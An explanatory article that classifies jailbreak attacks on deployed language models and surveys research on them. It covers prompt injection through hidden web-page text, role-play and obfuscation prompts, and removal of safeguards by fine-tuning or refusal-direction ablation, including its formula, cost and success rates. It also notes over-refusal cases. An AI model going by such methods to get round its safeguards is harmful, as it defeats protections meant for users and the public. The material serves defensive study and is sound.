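# Jailbreak attacks on deployed language models: code modification, data manipulation and social engineering compared

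## Jailbreaks and the parts of a deployed language model

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model produce output, or take actions, that its safeguards exist to prevent. A language model is the program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it computes what is likely to come next in a given text. A safeguard is any measure that restricts the model once people are using it. The developer may train the restriction into the model, or someone may add it outside the model as a filter, a standing instruction or a limit on who gets an account.

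The term "jailbreak" comes from early iPhones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to remove limits Apple had built in, often to install software Apple had not approved. The comparison is imperfect because a jailbroken phone runs altered software until an update undoes the change, whereas most people who jailbreak an assistant alter nothing. They type something and get an answer the developer wanted to block, and the next customer uses the same model as before. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the term only loosely apt, because restrictions on AI work by probability and amount to "words guarding words". That description fits refusals and most filters, but not restrictions such as account limits, which are ordinary software.

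Companies disagree about how broadly to define "jailbreak". In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, limited the term to unusual ways of prompting a model. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft defines it more broadly, as any technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. This definition includes tampering with the model or its data, even if the attacker never writes a clever prompt.

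### One request through a hosted assistant

Suppose a rail company runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether her dog may travel on the night train. The rail company, called the operator, rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers run it. The model receives her question as one part of a much longer text.

The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, comes at the top of that text. The rail company might use it to tell the assistant to stay polite and discuss only travel. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, divides this layer into "system" messages, which only OpenAI can add, and "developer" messages, which come from whoever built the application. Users may be unaware of both kinds of message.

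The conversation history comes next. The weights do not change between turns, so the text must include the earlier messages each time. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what was dropped. An operator using OpenAI's programming interface (API) can also submit an invented history, including replies the model never wrote.

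The software may then search the rail company's rulebook and paste in the paragraph on pets. Memory works similarly. The product stores notes from past conversations and inserts them into later ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions and monitoring among the things the product includes beyond the model.

The software now uses the weights for the first time. These are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Sampling settings determine how it chooses among them. At a "temperature" of zero it takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely ones. This randomness is one reason why the same question can get different replies. The software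 then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

The assistant may need to look up tonight's timetable with a tool to answer the question about the dog. A system or developer message lists the available tools, the model writes a message addressed to one of them, and the software runs that tool and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again, and so on until it ends its turn. Some tools send emails or delete files, so a jailbreak can lead to actions as well as text.

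A safety classifier is a separate model that checks a deployed model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In January 2026 Anthropic described replacing its separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that evaluates a reply together with the message that prompted it. A reply about "food flavorings", for example, looks harmless unless it is read alongside the attacker's instruction to use that phrase for chemical reagents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the conference paper on the system, adds a two-stage check: classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing each token.

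Some checks happen after the reply is sent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers and then offline abuse detection, with a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

The model receives the system prompt, history, rulebook and timetable as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its computation keeps the parts separate. The application labels each message with its source, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks those sources. OpenAI's rules come above the operator's, and the operator's above the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. But the model follows this ranking only as well as it has learned to. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave an operator's instructions the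 same priority as text from untrusted sources, and they proposed training on examples where the two conflict. OpenAI now trains its models to follow such a ranking, but acknowledges that its production models do not fully match the Model Spec.

### Why refusal is a tendency and not a rule

Developers train the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to give the token that comes next a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, and whatever the training text contained about poisons or malware has also shaped its weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, turns this model into an assistant. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned its models on lists of messages in which the model plays only one of the participants.

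Refusal training is further training of the same kind. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a score for each reply, and give refusals of harmful requests a high score. They usually include harmless requests that look alarming, so that the model keeps answering those.

Safety training makes refusal the more likely continuation for requests that resemble the training examples. It does not add code that checks the topic and stops the reply, and it does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. The same weights that produce the refusal could also produce the dangerous answer. A request that resembles the training examples less, because of its language, framing or length, may make refusal less likely. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 account that training can never cover every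 possible behaviour, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

A model can also refuse too much. Scale AI's *Fortress* tests models with more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. One score measures how readily a model produces harmful content, and another measures how often it refuses the harmless version. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first score but be useless. Classifiers face the same trade-off because they also learn their boundary from examples. Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" for its Claude Fable 5 model, so the cybersecurity classifiers block many innocent requests near the boundary in order to let fewer dangerous ones through.

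### Who can write to which part

The rail company's assistant is a hosted model, meaning that the weights stay on the developer's servers and everyone else sends it text and gets text back. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Someone who runs one alone at home is both operator and user, and can also take over much of the developer's role.

| Part | Hosted model | Open-weight model that one person runs alone |
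|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone whose text the developer collects | The same for the original training; the person for any further training |
| Weights | The developer; customers indirectly, where the developer sells fine-tuning | The person |
| System prompt | The operator, with additions from the developer | The person |
| Conversation history | The user, by sending messages; the operator, freely | The person |
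| Retrieved documents and memory | Whoever can edit the web page, file or mailbox; the user, for memory | The same outsiders, if the person connects the model to outside sources |
| Sampling settings | The operator, within the developer's limits | The person |
| Tools | The operator and the developer | The person |
| Classifiers | The developer, and the operator for any it adds | The person, if there are any |

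The last row is less simple than it used to be. To change a classifier trained on examples, a company has to collect new examples and retrain it. Fortune (2025) reported on OpenAI classifiers that apply a written policy instead, so an operator can adjust the filter by editing a document. Anyone else who gains access to the document can adjust the filter the same way.

Many businesses fall between the two columns. They download an open-weight model and serve it to customers, who can change no more than the rail company's customers can. The model runs without classifiers unless the business installs some, so a lot depends on how the model was originally trained. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security firm Gray Swan, said in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a company hosting such a model itself will want it to be reasonably aligned by default.

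Researchers also sort attackers by how much of the system they can inspect. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like any ChatGPT user. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the probability of a refusal. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing token probabilities, having a copy of the system prompt, or being able to fine-tune the model on one's own examples without getting the weights. Authors define grey-box access differently, so the label alone is not very informative. Attackers also move between levels, for example by developing a prompt with full access to an open-weight model and then trying it on a hosted one.

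### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works under a stated test. The rate means little unless readers know the requests, the attack, the number of tries and the standard for success. The standard matters because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be wrong or useless.

The interpretation of a jailbreak success rate depends most on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. At the lower rate, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and about an 89% chance in 50.

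Real attempts are not independent. Some requests fail however often an attacker repeats them and others work at once, so the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. Attackers also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), commenting on the instruction-hierarchy paper, argued that lowering the chance of finding an exploit just means that attackers try harder until they find one.

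Some testers therefore report the success rate over many tries. Gray Swan (2026), which says it funds its public evaluations itself, launched a tracker in December that includes prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content the model processes. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Under the independence assumption, a success rate of about 17% per attack is enough to produce the 94.3% figure. Two equally weak models could therefore appear in a table at 17% and 94% if one rate were per attack and the other over 15 attacks.

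Other testers count techniques that work across many requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the nonprofit ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. It found 448 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and none on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet on OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests (Astra refused 91.5%). The two results are compatible because OpenAI measured refusals request by request, while FAR.AI looked for a reusable technique and used different attacks. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% for attacks drawn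 that way.

A rate can measure how often attempts find a weakness or how often a known one works, and the two may differ greatly. In tests of its newer classifiers, Anthropic counted one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That rate describes the search, which a person who already has a working technique does not need to repeat.

### Jailbreak, prompt injection and ordinary misuse

A school's tutoring assistant is instructed not to give pupils finished homework answers. A pupil gets one by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer aloud. This is a jailbreak, though a very mild one, because a safeguard covered the request and the pupil's wording got round it.

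Prompt injection is an attack in which the model treats text it was given to process as an instruction to follow. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a page of restaurant reviews, and the summary recommends the soup because the owner has hidden a line on the page telling AI systems to do so. The user did nothing wrong, and the recommendation breaks no safety rule.

If a man asks an assistant for a convincing excuse to miss his cousin's dinner and gets one, he has used it to deceive somebody. This is ordinary misuse rather than a jailbreak, because no safeguard covered the request and he had nothing to bypass.

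In March 2024, Willison complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection needs an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Blue41, a site at the Belgian university KU Leuven, by contrast treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as one method that can serve it, so a single attack can be both. The hidden line would have been both if it had made the assistant email the reader's passwords to the restaurant, against a safeguard on private data.

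Whether something is misuse or a jailbreak depends on what the developer has chosen to prevent. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them, so a user who gets Claude to reveal one has not bypassed any restriction. The same trick would be a jailbreak if an operator had told the model to keep its instructions secret. In the summer of 2026, according to Techzine, Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to look for security holes by presenting an attack exercise as a request to repair code, and the United States government responded with export restrictions on the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and less capable models could find the same holes. Its published rules now treat finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and its classifiers block such requests only some of the time.

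## Classifying attacks by what the attacker changes

The part of a system that an attacker changes is the attack's point of intervention. It sorts jailbreaks into three categories.

Code modification is any attack that changes the model's weights or the software, instructions and settings around it. Examples include retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing, deleting a safety classifier and rewriting a system prompt. "Code" is a loose term here, since weights are numbers and a system prompt is ordinary prose.

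Data manipulation is any attack that changes the model's training data or the data the model reads while in use. The attacker plants text in a training set, a web page or a mailbox and waits for someone else's system to collect or read it.

Social engineering is any attack that changes only how the model interprets the attacker's own input, leaving the weights, software and documents as they were. In ordinary security usage, the phrase means tricking people, for instance by phoning a bank clerk and posing as the manager. Some attacks in this category resemble that. Others use strings of gibberish that a program found by trial and error and that would persuade nobody, but they belong in the same category because the attacker still changes only the message.

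No standards body appears to use these three names together, so the grouping is informal. The label "social engineering" could also confuse readers, because AI companies use it for scams that criminals commit with a model's help. Anthropic, for example, uses it this way when listing the kinds of fraud that its cybersecurity classifiers do not cover.

### Three questions that assign an attack

What did the attacker write to? Does the change outlast the conversation? Whom does it affect?

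Suppose the rail company's assistant can issue free-travel codes, and its system prompt restricts them to staff who give a staff number. An attacker wants the model to accept that ticket inspectors don't need to give one. He could say so in the chat, which is social engineering and affects only his own conversation until it ends. If he has a login to the company's rulebook, he could add the exemption to the page on staff travel. This is data manipulation, and it affects every customer whose question brings up the page until someone corrects it. If he gets into the company's account with the model's developer, he could write the exemption into the system prompt. This is code modification, and it affects every conversation until someone notices.

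In all three cases, the model receives the same false sentence and may issue the same code. The rail company couldn't tell from the reply which of the three had happened, so it would have to find out what had changed.

The answer to the first question determines the category. The answers to the other two usually point to the same category, but not always. A person who alters an open-weight model at home makes a lasting change that affects nobody else, while a customer who raises the temperature for a single request changes the settings for only one reply. Both are code modification, because the first person changed the model's weights and the customer changed its settings.

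How long a change lasts and whom it affects are more useful criteria when it is unclear what the attacker wrote to. This is often unclear because everything reaches the model as one text. If an attacker pastes a doctored web page into his own chat, he has only sent a long message, and the attack is social engineering, because the change ends with the chat and affects nobody else. It becomes data manipulation if he puts the page on a public website where other people's assistants will read it.

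"Write to" has to mean "change directly." If someone slips false examples into a developer's dataset, the weights will change too, but through the developer's own training run, so the attack counts as data manipulation. Reading a part does not count as writing to it. If an attacker studies the weights of an open-weight model to devise a string of characters, then types that string into another company's chatbot, the attack is social engineering, however technical the preparation. An attack that writes to two parts belongs to both categories.

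### The dispute over scope

Not everyone would call all three categories jailbreaks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American nonprofit still updates, uses the word broadly. Its entry *LLM Jailbreak* covers both adversarial prompting and modifying a model's weights or safety mechanisms. Modification includes fine-tuning a model to refuse less, editing particular weights, attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and removing the filters. MITRE adds that modification requires an open model or full access to a closed one, and that people share the results in public registries such as Hugging Face.

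Anthropic's narrower definition covers only "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". If a student downloads an "uncensored" copy of an open-weight model and asks it in plain words for ransomware, this definition doesn't count that as a jailbreak, because the prompt wasn't unusual. MITRE's definition counts the earlier change to the weights as a jailbreak, carried out by whoever altered them rather than by the student.

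The narrow definition suits its source, an Anthropic post that proposes a draft severity scale and invites researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model. For the developer of an open-weight model, the same definition would leave out an attack available to anyone with the download and enough computing power. It also leaves unclear whether planted text counts. An instruction hidden on a web page is an unusual way of prompting, but the user did not write it.

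MITRE's definition of a jailbreak also omits poisoned training data and planted documents as ways to jailbreak a model. ATLAS mentions poisoned training data elsewhere, among the things attackers leave behind to keep access to a system.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the United States' standards institute, NIST, avoids the problem by using two terms. It classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, which is close to Anthropic's usage, and calls the removal of a model's refusals by further training "fine-tuning circumvention". Both come under "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, and is close to the broad sense of "jailbreak". A comparison of the three categories needs the broad sense because the narrow one would rule out code modification.

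Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the narrow sense mathematically in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research). They treat the safety-trained model as a fixed function *M*. The attacker takes a harmful prompt *P* that *M* would refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and submits *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the reply, *M*(*T*(*P*)), fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge never sees *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have disguised the request too well for the judge to compare the reply with it.

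This formula does not cover code modification, which replaces *M* with a different function and can leave *P* unchanged. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who cannot access the training data, fine-tune the model or "pre-fill" its reply by writing its first words, because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour without outside tampering.

*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines attacks on text models in much the same way, as a search for the input most likely to produce the attacker's target output. The survey also includes backdoors and malicious fine-tuning, which fall outside this definition because they change the model itself.

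### How published classifications divide the field

Most published schemes start by sorting attacks by something other than where the attack intervenes. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares its short title with another survey, first divides 272 studies by whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access. Within each group, it then records where the attack intervenes and how it works.

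Classifying attacks first by the attacker's access separates some attacks that change the same part of the system and groups others that change different parts. The white-box branch includes malicious fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It also includes optimised suffixes, which are strings of characters that the attacker calculates using the weights and adds to a prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The black-box branch includes both poisoned retrieval sources and typed prompts. A defender can infer from the access required who could have prepared an attack, but not which part of the system it changed.

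Mao and colleagues also sort attacks by stage (training or use) and by level (prompt, inference or model). The stage separates poisoned training data from typed prompts well enough, but it groups planted documents with typed prompts because both take effect during use. The levels do little to separate attacks by what the attacker changes. The inference level combines "scene nesting", in which the attacker wraps a request in a story, with attacks on the outside knowledge base that a model consults. The model level combines fine-tuning with gradient-based methods, many of which use the weights only to find a better prompt.

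NIST's list of four attacker capabilities comes closest to the three categories. Model control is the ability to change the weights, either directly, if they are public, or through a fine-tuning service. Training data control is the ability to insert or alter training examples, and resource control is the ability to edit documents or web pages that the model will read. Data manipulation covers both training data control and resource control. Query access is the ability to send the model messages.

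NIST's list does not match these three categories exactly. Query access can include adjusting settings such as temperature, which belongs under code modification. Model control covers only the weights, so the list has no obvious place for someone who rewrites a system prompt or switches off a filter. NIST also sorts first by the attacker's goal, so the same attack can appear several times. For example, poisoned training data can be used to disrupt a service, corrupt its answers or get past its restrictions.

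Several other classifications cover only prompts. The simplest separates token-level attacks, which adjust individual tokens and often produce nonsense, from prompt-level attacks, which use readable language. *Jailbreaking Taxonomy* (2025), from the data company Innodata, quotes a description of prompt-level attacks as "social-engineering-based, semantically meaningful prompts". That description excludes gibberish from social engineering, although the three-way grouping includes it. Xu and colleagues compare 34 attacks, all of which fall into a single category by point of intervention. They mark 23 as prompt-level, eight as token-level and three as both.

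*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) presents a finer scheme based on an experiment. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome tried to make Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, break its rules. The researchers then labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations using seven families of technique: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation (claiming special authority), cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning.

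The last of these can mislead readers. Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean manipulating the context of a conversation by escalating gradually, asserting false facts or supplying many invented examples of the model complying. No student altered any training data. This family had the highest success rate of the seven, at 17.2% of 198 conversations, but that figure is evidence about social engineering. It also comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence about the leading assistants of 2026.

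The term "training-derived" in Zhou, Sun and Meng's *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* can cause a similar confusion. The paper sorts 43 attack methods by the weakness each one exploits, and it applies this term to half of its scheme. One method in that half is translating a request into a language that was rare in the training data. The weakness comes from training, but the attacker only types a request in that language.

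The surveys also differ on whether an attack may have more than one label. Xu and colleagues label each attack by its dominant mechanism, so their category counts sum to the total number of attacks. Hong and colleagues apply every label that fits, which shows which techniques an attack combines. Giarrusso and colleagues do the same, assigning 2,296 labels from seven families to 1,364 conversations. One successful conversation can therefore raise the success rate of several families, so a family's rate does not isolate the effect of its technique.

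Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, made the widest search of the literature in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and arranged them in a taxonomy with 507 end points. They placed each end point in a grid of four targets and six techniques, and defined each technique by the layer of defence it gets past. They set aside 414 types of attack on the training phase because those assume a different kind of attacker.

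| Classification | Sorts by | Code modification | Data manipulation | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Access, then intervention point and mechanism | Malicious fine-tuning, edited weights, disabled safeguards, changed generation settings | Backdoors from poisoned training feedback, poisoned retrieval sources | Rewritten prompts, automated prompt search, multi-turn attacks, optimised suffixes |
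| Mao and colleagues | Stage and level | Fine-tuning, distillation, tampering with weights | Backdoors planted through training data, attacks on knowledge bases | Disguised and rewritten prompts, scene nesting, gradient-based prompt search |
| NIST | Goal, then capability | Model control | Training data control, resource control | Query access, except for settings |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism; also token or prompt level | Left out | Left out | All seven mechanisms, both levels |
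| Giarrusso and colleagues | Technique of the prompt | None | None, despite the family's name | All seven families |
| Zhou and colleagues | Weakness exploited | None | None | All four types of weakness |
| Iyer and colleagues | Target and defence layer | A few attacks on text generation; changed weights left out | Indirect injection; poisoned training data left out | Instructions, persuasion, obfuscation and most attacks through images or sound |

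Only the right-hand column has an entry for every scheme. A survey of "jailbreak attacks" may therefore cover only social engineering, in which case its conclusions about which attacks are common or effective apply only to typed prompts.

### What the point of intervention adds

Developers often sort jailbreaks by type of harm, such as weapons, malware or fraud. This shows which answers matter most, but not how the attacker got them. In the rail company's case, the harm is always a stolen travel code, but the repair depends on what the attacker changed. If he lied in the chat, the developer can train the model to be more suspicious, or the company can have its software check staff numbers. If he edited the rulebook, someone has to correct the page and find out who had the login. If he edited the system prompt, the company has to restore it and secure its account. Making the model more suspicious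 would not help much there, because developers train models to trust the system prompt.

Harm labels also come late. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the intent over several innocent-looking messages in a long conversation, so the harm becomes visible only near the end. Until then, a filter that looks for harmful content has little to detect.

Technique labels describe those intermediate steps but do not show who is at risk. An instruction to play a character without rules is role-play whether the attacker types it or hides it on a web page. An attacker who types it is the only person who gets the answer, but one who hides it on a web page can affect a stranger's assistant that has access to the stranger's email. The victim is then the stranger, who has no reason to suspect anything.

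Benchmarks divide along a similar line. Iyer and colleagues mapped three of the main ones onto their grid. HarmBench tests attacks in the user's own prompt, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test instructions planted in outside data, known as indirect injection. HarmBench shared no cells with the other two, and the three together covered at most six of the 24 cells. A good score on HarmBench is therefore no evidence that a model can safely read an untrusted web page. Of the 49 types of indirect injection, 45 aimed to take over tools or systems, whereas persuasion and obfuscation nearly always aimed to get forbidden answers.

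These counts depend on a language model's classifications. Human checkers judged 92% of a sample of 200 correct, but a second model chose the same cell for only 80.5% of them. The two models mostly disagreed about the technique, and they agreed on the target 94.5% of the time. Names are even less reliable than techniques for classifying attacks. One well-known suffix attack, usually called GCG, appears under 29 different names in 376 papers, although the attacker changes the same thing in all of them.

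The three categories are very uneven, and knowing what the attacker changes cannot explain why a prompt works. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for describing how attackers carry out an attack but not which weakness lets it succeed, so defenders can only react. "Social engineering", for example, covers prompts that work because a language was rare in the model's safety training and prompts that work because a long text drew the model's attention away from the harmful part. Anyone trying to stop typed attacks has to know which weakness is involved, because the first calls for broader training data and the second for something like splitting up the input.

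Technique labels can also help with detection. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it in the instructions, a net gain of 11 conversations. But all 91 were jailbreaks, so the experiment did not measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag innocent users when given the taxonomy.

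## Changing a model's weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter its weights until it stops refusing harmful requests. Anyone who uses the altered copy then needs no clever wording. Researchers call this tampering, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) also uses the term for changes to a model's activations while it runs. Both kinds of change count as code modification.

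The best-known attack of this kind is fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. This works because refusal training changes little of what the model learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more training can bring a hidden ability back. An attacker therefore only has to make the model more likely to start answering.

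According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer were consistently enough to undo the safeguards that existed before their work. Each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text, which was about 30,000 tokens in their experiments. Three hundred such steps would use about 9 million tokens, one sixty-thousandth of the 550 billion they had trained their models on.

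Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakens many safeguards, so a hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own discharge letters may accidentally make it refuse less often. Customers who use a vendor's fine-tuning service can do the same to a hosted model.

### Removing one direction

Fine-tuning can remove refusal without revealing where in the model it is located. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each token, a model holds a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these arrows separately for harmful and harmless instructions, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction.

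Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A harmful request produces the activation (2, 11). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives its component along the refusal direction: 2 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.8 = 10. Removing that component means subtracting 10 times the direction, or (6, 8). This leaves (−4, 3), whose component along the refusal direction is zero. A harmless request with the activation (−8, 6) has no component along that direction to begin with, so the removal doesn't change it.

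For an activation *x* and a direction *r* of length 1, the general formula is *x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*. In the toy example, this removes one of two dimensions. In a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, it would remove one of 5,120 dimensions, which helps explain how the model can keep the rest of its abilities.

Before the change, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the component removed, they refused far fewer and produced harmful text instead. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also showed that editing the weights can make the removal permanent, with exactly the same effect. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers.

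The altered models were about as capable as before. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell more consistently, by 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

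An altered Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark when its default system prompt was in place, and with 79.9% when the prompt was removed. Someone who runs a private copy can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open weights.

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof. They did not know what the direction represented, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and they had no access to the leading closed models.

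### More than one direction

A model can have more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging and found cones of them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the two-dimensional example, a cone would be the wedge between two arrows, and removing any arrow inside the wedge would weaken refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the attack became less reliable as the number of dimensions increased.

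These directions could still have reflected a single mechanism, because even directions at right angles to each other can interact when later layers of the model mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues set a stricter condition: removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in any layer. They found several directions that nearly met it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made attacks succeed more often, and removing four or more beat the 2024 method. This is good evidence for several mechanisms, though the researchers used the same target replies to find all the directions and may have missed others.

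Removing one well-chosen direction still disables most safety refusals, so the correction changes the explanation of the attack more than the threat it poses. The correction matters more to defenders, because a monitor that tracks only one direction could miss an attack on another.

Refusals also differ by subject. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that a model might decline, from requests for help with crimes to questions too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction, and many of these directions were far apart, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of dangerous requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or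 beyond their abilities. Only a direction drawn from all eleven sets suppressed every kind of refusal.

A model that no longer refuses may still represent a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction in place.

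Newer tests on six small open models show how large the effect can be. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) compared the unaltered models with versions whose refusal was disabled by removing either a refusal direction or individual neurons (small computing units inside the model) associated with refusal. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that drew at least one harmful reply in 20 tries.

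| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 96 | 92 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 93 | 93 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 89 | 95 |

Counting the best of 20 tries raises every figure in all three columns. Removing refusal took away nearly all the protection the first three models had. The last two hardly refused to begin with, so doing so gained almost nothing and usually lowered the score.

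### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model for harm, as an attacker would, and adjusts the weights so that such attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues presented an early version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their protected Llama 3 8B scored 28.1% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 59.7% on economics. They also reported that users could still fine-tune the model on economics without losing the protection.

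However, outside testers found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning (Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, as cited by O'Brien and colleagues). The protected models also wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Developers must choose the simulated attacks before release, but a real attacker can study the finished model and try a different attack.

Other defences work on the activations. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects, so that it can no longer use the information it has about them. O'Brien and colleagues found that it worked well against prompt attacks, but quickly stopped working once they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Honest users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes may therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it.

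Comparing defences is difficult because a weak attack makes any defence look good. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore tries many attack settings for each model. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The most damaging was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. Triplet was among the best defences that developers can add after pretraining.

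Two other studies from 2026 criticise the focus on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* covers attacks that involve no training, on three models: Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B (whose developers built safety into pretraining) and a Llama 3.2 1B with a "self-destructive" safeguard. Some attacks removed refusal from the activations. Others left the weights untouched, using a malicious system prompt and supplying the opening words of the reply. Harmful replies increased substantially, even though some safeguards were designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning.

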